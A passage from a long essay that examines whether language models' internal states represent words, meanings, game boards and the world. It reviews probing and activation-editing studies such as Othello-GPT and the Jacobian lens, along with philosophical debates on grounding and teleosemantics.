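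Testing on new words is one such limit. When the team trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, it scored low, a problem that testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed. The limit is justified because the claim that a model represents the subject's number is about subjects in general, so a mapping that works for "keys" and "cabinets" but not for "ladders" doesn't support it.

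A second restriction is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate an activation but can't carry out an algorithm of their own. For the largest Pythia model, the linear mapping's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex mapping scored almost perfectly from the start, so the linear mapping's score is more informative. But even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

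Sutter and colleagues don't think there is a principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be, and recommend deciding case by case. Researchers who allow only linear mappings are assuming, without proof, that networks encode things linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation serves as such a variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use non-linear ones. A linear restriction may therefore cause researchers to overlook some real representations. That risk seems acceptable, because passing a test that every network passes, trained or not, can't be evidence that a network represents anything.

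## What have the tests found inside language models?

Researchers have found internal states in language models that carry information about words, meanings, positions in a game and steps in an answer that the model doesn't write out. They have shown that the models use many of these states, but they have rarely checked whether a model's mistakes come from one of these states having the wrong value, which is how Harding would test for misrepresentation. The most thorough experiments used small models or simple tasks.

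### Joining fragments into words

Token identity is a poor example of a representation, even though everything a model does depends on which tokens it receives. The misrepresentation criterion requires that a state can be wrong about what it represents, and no text can make the program fetch the wrong embedding for a token.

Words are a better case, because tokenisers often split them at points unrelated to meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokeniser of Llama-2-7B splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last token of such a word, information about the separate tokens fades within the early layers. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of a process that replaces the fragments with a state for the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) likewise reports that the feed-forward steps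 produce a state for the whole word, which then appears in the activation at the word's last token.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used interventions to find out where this happens. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary and gave the model each word split in two. Near the end of the 32-layer model, they compared the activation at the second fragment with the activation for the intact word. The model's most likely next token was the same for both versions 78% of the time among the fifth of words whose activations were most similar, and 24% of the time among the fifth whose activations were least similar.

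Busigin and Pinter then compared pairs of words that share a fragment. The model joins "po" and "or" into "poor" well, with a similarity of 0.91, but joins "err" and "or" badly, at 0.48. Only the first fragment differs, and it can influence the second position only through attention. They copied the output of the second layer's attention step from the successful word into the unsuccessful one. Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the unaltered run and a full reconstruction of the successful word. In pairs that share the first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward step closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to bring a signal from the first fragment, and the feed-forward step seems to combine that signal with the second fragment. Busigin and Pinter report that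 the two steps play the same roles in twelve models.

They also multiplied the feed-forward output by various amounts and found that the similarity changed smoothly. They take this to rule out the idea that the step retrieves a stored word. That seems too strong, because scaling down a stored vector after retrieving it would also reduce its influence smoothly.

The failures are the most interesting results for the question of misrepresentation. When the model received "advanced" split into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were starting "draft" or "diet". This is a specific mistake about which word is present. A probe on the early layers could predict whether the model would join the pieces correctly, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in natural text. However, the splits were artificial, since the tokeniser would normally have kept these words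 whole.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A model that has joined fragments into a word may still have a state that tracks only the word's spelling, not its meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for states that track meaning by studying how models copy text. They studied attention heads, the separate attention operations that a layer runs in parallel. Earlier research had found heads that copy one token at a time from earlier in the text, and Feucht and colleagues asked whether other heads copy whole words.

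In one test, a text contains a string of random tokens, then a word such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser cuts into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then the random string again. The next token should be "w". The team took each head's output at this point and inserted it into a run where the earlier text was different. If this raised the probability of "ax" one step later, the head was probably carrying the word and not just its next token. When random tokens replaced the word, the largest effects on the token after next were at most a third as big, so these heads don't simply copy any string. Few heads ranked highly both for copying words and for copying single tokens.

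The researchers then disabled each group of heads by replacing its output with an average taken from unrelated text. They gave the model lists of ten words to copy, translate or otherwise convert, with these results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Without the word-copying heads | Without the token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Unaffected | Fails |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
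| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Much worse | Largely unaffected |

When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased. For example, it turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". They compare the model to a patient with a brain injury who could no longer sound words out and read "canary" as "parrot".

This is good evidence that the model uses some states that follow meaning and others that follow tokens, because disabling each group harms different tasks. The finding also goes beyond Yetman's imaginary translator, which grouped words by their letters and so had no basis for replacing a word with a synonym. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B but less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and the contrast was weaker for words that are single tokens. The study didn't test whether these states are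 wrong when the model makes a mistake of its own. It also doesn't settle whether a state that follows a word's meaning is about anything outside language.

### Unspoken steps, shared concepts and planned rhymes

Feucht and colleagues also report that the word-copying heads output states that don't depend on the word's language. They mention another group's finding that such states lean toward English in some tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes states shared across languages in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also describes reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out and rhyme words that it chooses in advance.

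A newer Anthropic study tests all three with a different method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find states that a model could put into words, even if it doesn't do so. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

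where $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same or a later position. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in the first activation alters the second, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. Combining it with the model's output step gives each token in the vocabulary a direction. An activation that extends far along the direction for "spider" tends, on average, to make the model say "spider" now or later. The team averaged over many prompts because a single prompt might connect the activation to the word only by accident.

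The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. To test whether the model uses what the lens detects, they swap an activation's values along two directions, such as those for "spider" and "ant", and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

| Prompt | What the lens detects | Replaced with | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" | spider | ant | 8 becomes 6 |
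| Complete a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night," | fight | light | "coming fight" becomes "morning light" |
| A question in Chinese asking for the opposite of 小 (small) | big, in English | long, in English | 大 (big) becomes 长 (long) |

Neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the first prompt or its answer. In the couplet, the swap changes both the rhyme and the word before it, so a state linked to a later word affects what the model writes before reaching it. The Chinese example suggests that the model uses a state associated with an English word to produce an answer in Chinese.

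On 50 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, exchanging that step for another produced the answer appropriate to the new step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model finds the animal before it computes the number of legs. If the exchange worked because the direction for "ant" already contained a little of the answer "6", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

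The researchers built the lens from effects on output, which might seem to guarantee its success. They therefore located the intermediate steps a second way, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same thing in different words. The part of this average that the lens could express accounted for only about 10 to 15% of its variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

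Another experiment bears on whether representation is relative to a task, as Harding's criteria imply and Yetman denies. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed accordingly. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the exchanges' strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

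One experiment favours Harding. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages in various languages. With a Spanish passage, the lens detected "Spanish" whether the model was naming the language, naming an author who wrote in it, continuing the passage or checking it for sentences in another language. When the team replaced this internal state with the one for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and identified a French sentence in it. The "Spanish" state was therefore present in all four tasks but used in only two, so it doesn't explain the model's fluent Spanish.

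These swaps show that a wrong value can produce a matching wrong answer. After "ant" replaces "spider", the prompt is still about an animal that spins webs, so if the state represents that animal, it now misrepresents it. That supports Harding's requirement that error be possible in principle, but the researchers caused this error, and they didn't report whether the model's ordinary mistakes arise in the same way. The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name. The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, though the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Independent checks on Anthropic's models are limited, but Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example with an open model.

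### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

It is hard to say exactly what a correct internal state for "spider" would be, but a board game has one correct position at every moment. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times since the players placed them.

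In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The embeddings were initially random, so nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4, or that there was a board. The team trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 112,000 games from human championships.

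On new games, the first version's preferred next move was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with less than 7% for an untrained network. To test whether memorised games could explain this, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5. C5 is one of four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy's moves were still legal 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. Yetman treats this result as strong evidence against the look-up view, and it does rule out a stored list of games. Li and colleagues acknowledge that games with different openings can reach the same position, so some of the positions may have been familiar. But the network received only sequences of moves, and those sequences were new.

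The researchers next trained probes to tell from an activation whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the probes' error rate at the best layer of each network. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

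The non-linear probe's success is ambiguous because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, such a probe might recover the list of moves from the activation and work out the position itself. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, even though that network also preserves some information about the moves. This is evidence against their explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because training might have made the list of moves easier to recover.

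Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They took a partly played game, chose a square such as E6, and adjusted the activation until the probe's output for that square changed from white to black. They had to repeat the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original colour. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if it had kept predicting moves for the original board. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, so the model can't have learned how to respond to each of these boards individually. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

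Li and colleagues' successful probe was non-linear, which was a worry because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this worry by showing that a linear probe could read the board from the same network when discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

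A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let the colour $c$ be 1 for black and −1 for white. Then

$$c = m \times s$$

If an activation contains $m$ and $s$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one, but no weighted sum of them equals their product. The first linear probes failed because the researchers labelled discs by colour, as people looking at the board naturally would, while the network had organised the information by whose disc it was. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since applied new probing methods to several other language models trained on the game.

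Othello-GPT clearly meets the information and use criteria. As for misrepresentation, an edited activation is wrong about the actual game, and it leads the model to moves that would be legal if the edited board were the real one. Errors may also arise without editing, because smaller probes were less accurate on squares whose discs had only just changed. Li and colleagues didn't report whether the model's rare illegal moves followed from such errors.

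The evidence for a structural correspondence is weaker. When the team plotted the probes' vectors for all the squares, those for neighbouring squares tended to lie close together, roughly forming a grid. But the plot for the untrained network also showed a grid, though a jumbled one. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would require the model to rely on these distances, and no test showed that it does.

### An earlier test with beakers and treasure chests

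The idea of editing a described situation is older than Othello-GPT. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used BART and T5, two transformers from around 2019 that process the whole input text in both directions before generating output. They gave the models descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain the liquid, and accounts of a text-based adventure game. In the game, if a chest contains only a key and the text continues "You pick up the key", the chest becomes empty, although no sentence mentions this.

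The test used linear probes to try to recover the final situation from the activations. The table compares T5 with the best result from a network with random weights and with simply assuming that nothing has changed since the start.

| | Beakers: each one right | Beakers: whole situation right | Game: each item right | Game: whole situation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
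| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| "Nothing has changed" | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The researchers had also trained the models on texts of each kind, but that training explains only part of the result. A version of T5 without it still gave the whole situation in the game correctly 38.9% of the time, while no model that had skipped the general pretraining got above 14.4%.

To test whether the models used the information in their activations, researchers started with two texts that described the same beakers. One text ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. The researchers took the activations for the first text and replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the matching ones from the other text. The mixture matched no text the model had read, but it should have represented both beakers as empty. With the mixture, 75%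 of T5's next instructions were compatible with two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% for the two texts' unmixed activations. For BART, the share rose from 20% and 16% to 58%.

Li, Nye and Andreas noted that even the better results were poor for tasks most people would find very simple, and they left open whether the models' errors in writing came from errors in these states. Still, they found evidence that the models use these states, and the models, unlike Othello-GPT, were trained largely on ordinary text.

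### Local rules and impossible streets

Othello-GPT may have learned the position on the board without learning the rules as a player would state them. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, examined the network's individual units and described many that seemed to follow narrow rules about a few squares each. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on those two squares now belong to that player.

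That rule is often right, but not always. If B4 already belonged to that player and C4 to the opponent, the new disc traps nothing along the row and C4 keeps its colour. A network that relied on this rule would need others to correct it. It would have a large collection of overlapping and sometimes conflicting rules instead of the single rule about trapped discs that a person learns. The experiment with the missing opening can't show whether a network uses the collection or the single rule, because a row of discs on one side of the board looks the same whatever the first move was.

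Othello-GPT's use of local rules is a good reason to deny that it understands the game as a person does, but it doesn't show that the network fails to represent the board. The rules are about which squares are occupied and by whom, so the network needs states that carry this information to follow them. The edits to the board worked because later steps depended on those states. Whether a state represents something is a separate question from how the network computes and uses it. Cells in an animal's visual cortex also respond to small patches of the scene, and most philosophers don't infer from this that the animal fails to represent what is in front of it.

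Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious problem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They argued that a high rate of legal next steps is weak evidence for an accurate internal model, because a system can often produce a legal step with little information about the overall situation. Their own tests use longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model that tracks the situation correctly should accept exactly the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, some continuation is possible after only one of them, and the model should accept it only there.

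Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always chose a turn that existed and usually found a good route, but they did badly on the researchers' new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted a model's directions, it contained many streets that don't exist, including some that are physically impossible. Rare forced detours also reduced one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds, whereas a driver with a decent map would find another way.

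Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello. The model trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly. This agrees with the earlier results, in which the championship model's preferred move was illegal 5.17% of the time, or about three times in a 60-move game, and probes read its board less accurately. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain much less information about what the rules allow. The championship model was also trained on far fewer games.

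A third criticism concerns how orderly a network is inside. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where people repeatedly chose among evolving images, and others from conventional training. In the network from the website, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth. In the conventionally trained network, such changes distorted the picture in ways that matched no part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models contain similar disorder. The experiment suggests that correct output doesn't guarantee a well-organised interior, but it is not direct evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and each drew only one image.

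### Are the representations absent or only partial?

In studies that examined and altered a model's internal activations, the contrary evidence suggests that its representations are partial. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board still holds after the discovery of the local rules, and the version trained on random games also passes Vafa and colleagues' tests. Gurnee and colleagues' exchanges failed in 30 to 46% of the two-step prompts, perhaps because the model had another route to the answer or because the lens had captured the intermediate step badly, but neither explanation would undermine the evidence from the exchanges that succeeded.

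Vafa and colleagues tested the taxi models' behaviour, not their activations. They drew the map with impossible streets from the directions a model gave, so it doesn't establish that the model itself contains such a map. The model might contain a distorted map, accurate pieces that don't fit together, or only habits suited to common routes. A distorted map would misrepresent Manhattan, but if the model has only habits, it may not represent the city at all. Its failures after detours show that its behaviour isn't robust across the whole city, so it wouldn't satisfy Yetman's conditions for representing Manhattan's streets as a whole. Researchers could help decide between these possibilities by editing a state thought to stand for the taxi's location and checking whether the next turns change to suit the new location.

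In the table below, "by editing" means that researchers made a state wrong and the output changed to match. The full test that Harding describes is to trace a model's ordinary mistakes to a wrong state and then fix those mistakes by correcting the state. None of the studies did this.

| Level | Information | Use | Misrepresentation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token number | Yes, by the designers' convention | Only to fetch the embedding | No | A label, so there is nothing to test |
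| Token identity | Yes | Yes | No, because the look-up can't go wrong | Strong for information and use |
| Whole word | Yes | Yes | Suggested by specific errors such as "d" for "draft" | Strong, but from words split artificially |
| Word meaning | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Fairly strong in three models, weaker in a fourth |
| Concept shared across languages | Yes | Yes, in the examples tested | By editing | Moderate |
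| Unspoken step in an answer | Yes | Yes, in 54 to 70% of prompts | By editing | Fairly strong, mostly from one company's models |
| Planned rhyme word | Yes | Yes, in the examples tested | By editing | Moderate |
| Position on an Othello board | Yes | Yes | By editing | Strong, but from a small model that knows only one game |
| Situation described in a text | Partly | Partly | By editing, for beakers only | Moderate, from models of about 2019 |
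| Street map of a city | Not tested inside the model | Not tested inside the model | Unclear | Evidence against a single accurate map |

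## Are a model's states about the world or only about text?

When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China" inside a model, its answers changed to match. The model evidently used the state they altered, but that doesn't settle what the state was about. If an activation that responds to "Paris" is a representation, it might represent the word, the statistics of how people use it, what people believe about Paris, or the city itself.

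### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could be about anything except other symbols, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters they looked up would lead only to more strings. Harnad had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He was asking whether the symbols themselves mean anything, whereas Searle, with his Chinese Room, had asked whether the machine understands them. Harnad thought the problem could be solved by combining such programs with neural networks.

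Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face a similar problem, although they compute with vectors instead of symbols. The vectors are less arbitrary than dictionary entries, because training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. But if their positions come entirely from text, the model may still only relate words to other words, as a dictionary does. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding", including links to sensory states and links to other words. They argue that the fundamental one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. A link from "Paris" to "Eiffel Tower" helps ground these words only if something already connects one of them to the world outside language.

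Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which Williams (2025) retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English, but by listening, it learns to predict how each person tends to reply. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. Its replies are sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with them. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

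The story makes it plausible that the octopus couldn't recognize a coconut. Whether any of its internal states is about coconuts depends on whether something other than that ability can connect a state to a thing. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) adds that learning from form alone doesn't limit a system to facts about form, because statistical analysis often uncovers variables that nobody recorded in the data. For example, raw text has no gender labels, but the older word vectors that could complete analogies captured the difference between "king" and "queen". He accepts that whether the vectors are connected to actual kings and queens is a separate question.

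### When the capital moves

Williams describes a case that separates some of the candidates. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news hasn't spread, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody has retrained the model, and it also answers "Warsaw". Whether one of its states is now wrong depends on what the state represents.

Another example shows that word statistics can differ from writers' beliefs. Williams thinks "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital. A model might therefore have a state that pairs Australia with Sydney, even though the people who write about the subject know the capital is Canberra.

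| If the state represents | Pairing Poland with Warsaw after the move | Pairing Australia with Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| which words tend to occur together | Correct | Correct |
| which city people believe is the capital | Correct | Mistaken |
| which city is the capital | Mistaken | Mistaken |

A state that represented only the presence of the word "Poland" would be correct whatever happened to Poland's capital. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest another possibility, that a model's unusual training might give its states contents that match no human concept, even though people wrote the training text.

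### Indirect links and training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the position in the last row of the table for at least some models. They take two requirements from mainstream theories of content. A state must carry information about what it represents, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

Information about the world may reach a model through several people. Officials work in Warsaw, journalists report on them, other people write encyclopaedias, and training on this writing gives the model a state that links Poland with Warsaw. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that much human knowledge is second-hand too, but they admit that a text-only model differs substantially because it depends on such sources for everything.

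Williams is doubtful about these chains. People often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That is a good reason to deny that a state of the octopus represents the presence of a coconut. It is a weaker reason to deny that states represent general facts, because text is an excellent guide to which city is the capital of Poland, wherever the writer is.

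Pretraining seems to fail the selection requirement, because it would go on rewarding "Warsaw" for as long as people kept writing it. Post-training often works differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict which answers human raters prefer, and its scores guide changes to the model's weights. Companies may ask raters to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers, training has selected it for carrying information about the world. The model's state for Poland's capital would then be wrong after the move, even if nobody had noticed.

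Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may be enough to make a model's states about the world in narrow domains, as when Othello-GPT learned to track the board because this helped it predict legal moves. Grindrod reports that they also suggest examples in a prompt can set a standard of correctness for the task. This is harder to accept, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and it isn't obvious what the examples select. They claim only that some states are about the world, not that the model has a mind or understands anything.

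Grindrod objects that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 improved on the best earlier results in a range of language tasks, even those of fine-tuned models. But on a theory of this kind, content depends on whether a state persists because it makes answers true, not on how much training improves performance. A short stage of training could make a state persist for that reason as well as a long one could.

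His objection is stronger if post-training hardly affects the states in question. Perhaps the model learned the link between Poland and Warsaw during pretraining, and post-training only taught it to answer questions politely. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the relevant states before and after post-training, and by checking whether false answers about capitals ever reduce the model's reward.

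Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes the objection to its limit by imagining a pretrained model that already performs so well that post-training changes none of its weights. The models before and after post-training are identical, but on this theory only the later one has the history that gives its states content about the world. If people then put copies of both online, the theory implies that copies of the later model refer to Warsaw and copies of the earlier one do not.

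Søgaard finds this absurd. But Millikan and Neander, who deny that Swampman has thoughts, already accept that exact duplicates can differ in content if their histories differ. Both sides can agree about everything that happened to the two models, so they disagree about the theory of content.

### Are the states about what people believe?

A rater who compares two answers usually relies on what she believes. If Poland's capital moved, a rater who hadn't heard the news would still prefer "Warsaw". One could therefore say that the model's state correctly represents what people believe about the capital.

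*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion using teleosemantics, the family of theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière also use. It argues that a pretrained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's output. It also argues that a system can understand without having states directed at the world. If so, whether a model has such states matters less than it seems.

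Deciding whether a model's states represent raters' beliefs or the world resembles the distality problem. A rater's belief about a city is nearer to the training signal than the city is, but that alone doesn't make it what the state represents. A pupil's geography marks also depend on what her teacher believes, yet she learns about Poland, not her teacher. Similarly, a model might respond to the facts by responding to raters' beliefs, as Neander's frog responds to objects by responding to light, provided that those beliefs usually depend on the facts and would change with them.

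The way raters work therefore matters. If they check each answer against an up-to-date atlas, a false answer will tend to lose even when they would otherwise have believed it. If an automatic test runs the model's program, the reward depends on whether the program works, whatever anyone believes. But if raters simply approve what sounds right to them, the model's states are more likely to represent what raters believe. These facts about training may differ from one subject to another, so one model could have some states about the world and others about opinion. A question of theory remains for cases like Warsaw, where the raters' beliefs matched the facts throughout training and differed from them only afterwards, because the training record is the same whichever of them the state represents.

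### Borrowed selection

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper cites work from 2026.) A frog that misses its flies goes hungry, so the animal whose cells represent flies also suffers from the errors. A language model doesn't depend on Warsaw the way a frog depends on flies. Training only selects text that satisfies human raters, and they are the ones in contact with the world, so the model's history of selection, in Cojocariu's phrase, "borrows its world-connection from human raters".

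He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, since they stop firing when it leaves. If Poland moved its capital, though, nothing in the model would change until somebody wrote about the move and somebody else used the text for training. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a model trained on Earth. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside unprotected would kill them, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

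The Mars example shows that a model's states can be dangerously out of date, but not that they are about nothing. A settler newly arrived from Earth might have the same thought out of habit, and it would be a mistake because it was about going outside. Cojocariu also compares a model to a map drawn from other maps, which preserves the geography although no one has visited the terrain. But such a map is still about the terrain and can put a river in the wrong place. The comparison helps him only because a map gets its content from the people who make and read it, and he would need a separate argument that activations do too.

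Cojocariu accepts that a real causal chain runs from the world to the model, and that training involves real selection. He rejects the conclusion that the model's states are about the world because he thinks organisms achieve grounding through experience, before they have words for what they encounter. In his view, no training on text could provide that. Shea, by contrast, counts learning from feedback as a source of function and doesn't require experience. The dispute between Cojocariu and the defenders of worldly content is therefore almost entirely about theory.

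*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also emphasises that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide text and feedback, and that people can distort those truths. It takes this to support an "anti-representationalist" account, on which truth and reference belong to the practice of using language. It adds that models' tendency to invent facts is consistent with this account. That tendency is equally consistent with the opposite view, because a state that is about the world can be false, so it is weak evidence either way.

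### A map of the world or a map of its vocabulary

Structural theories might seem to avoid the dispute about causes, because a map can match a city however the mapmaker got the information. Several studies have found such matches in language models. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard coordinate system for perceived colour. Colours that look alike tended to have similar activations, although the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark later used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from activations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that activations refer to objects in the world, partly on the basis of structural matches.

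Williams is more cautious, because such a match could be a coincidence or a side effect. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how the colours look. If a model relies on its activations matching how people use colour words, those activations will also match the colours to some extent, even if the model does not use that second match. Williams agrees with Gładziejewski and Miłkowski that a match matters only if the system exploits it, and he divides this requirement in two.

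First, the model's processing must respond to the relations among its states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, for example, but the brain's processing presumably doesn't depend on that. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2024 that when a model named the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to an activation that would otherwise have produced "Poland". Adding the same vector to the activation for China produced "Beijing", and for Somalia "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. This suggests that the model uses a relation that is roughly the same for many countries and their capitals.

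Second, the model's success must depend on how closely those relations match the thing they are supposed to represent. The octopus example raises a problem for this condition too. A text-only model receives and produces only text, so its tasks seem to be textual. If its task is to predict the next token, "Warsaw" still counts as a success after the capital moves, and the actual capital's location doesn't help explain that success. Williams replies, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, that training determines the task. Pretraining gives a model the task of producing probable text, but feedback on honesty can give it the task of answering truly, and by that standard "Warsaw" is a failure once the capital has moved.

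A model's training task doesn't determine what its internal states are about. A model that has learned only to predict text might use a state about real capitals. For example, to continue a story whose narrator is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and then change it to a wrong one. And a model trained to answer truthfully might rely on word statistics that usually give the right answer.

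Williams proposes an experiment to decide between these possibilities, using countries whose capital is not the city most often mentioned with them. Researchers would alter the activations at some layer so that the relations between countries and cities were closer to the real ones (Australia with Canberra, Nigeria with Abuja). Separately, they would alter the activations so that these relations were closer to the word statistics (Australia with Sydney, Nigeria with Lagos). Whichever change helped the model more would show which match it exploits. A change helps a pretrained model if the model then assigns higher probability to the text people actually write, and it helps a model with feedback training if the model then gives more true and appropriate answers.

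The test seems too easy for models with feedback training. If the model uses the relation at all, moving that relation toward the true capitals should make its answers more accurate, even if the model previously relied on word statistics. The test is more informative for pretrained models, because the true pairings would have to predict text better than the common ones. Neither version can distinguish tracking the world from tracking people's beliefs, since people who know the subject believe that Canberra is Australia's capital.

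Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023 on two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used a probe to move a city's activation closer to or further from the city's true latitude and longitude. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text. The experiment also left the rival match with word statistics untested. Better experiments could establish which match a trained model relies on, but Williams's use of training history to define success is a choice of theory.

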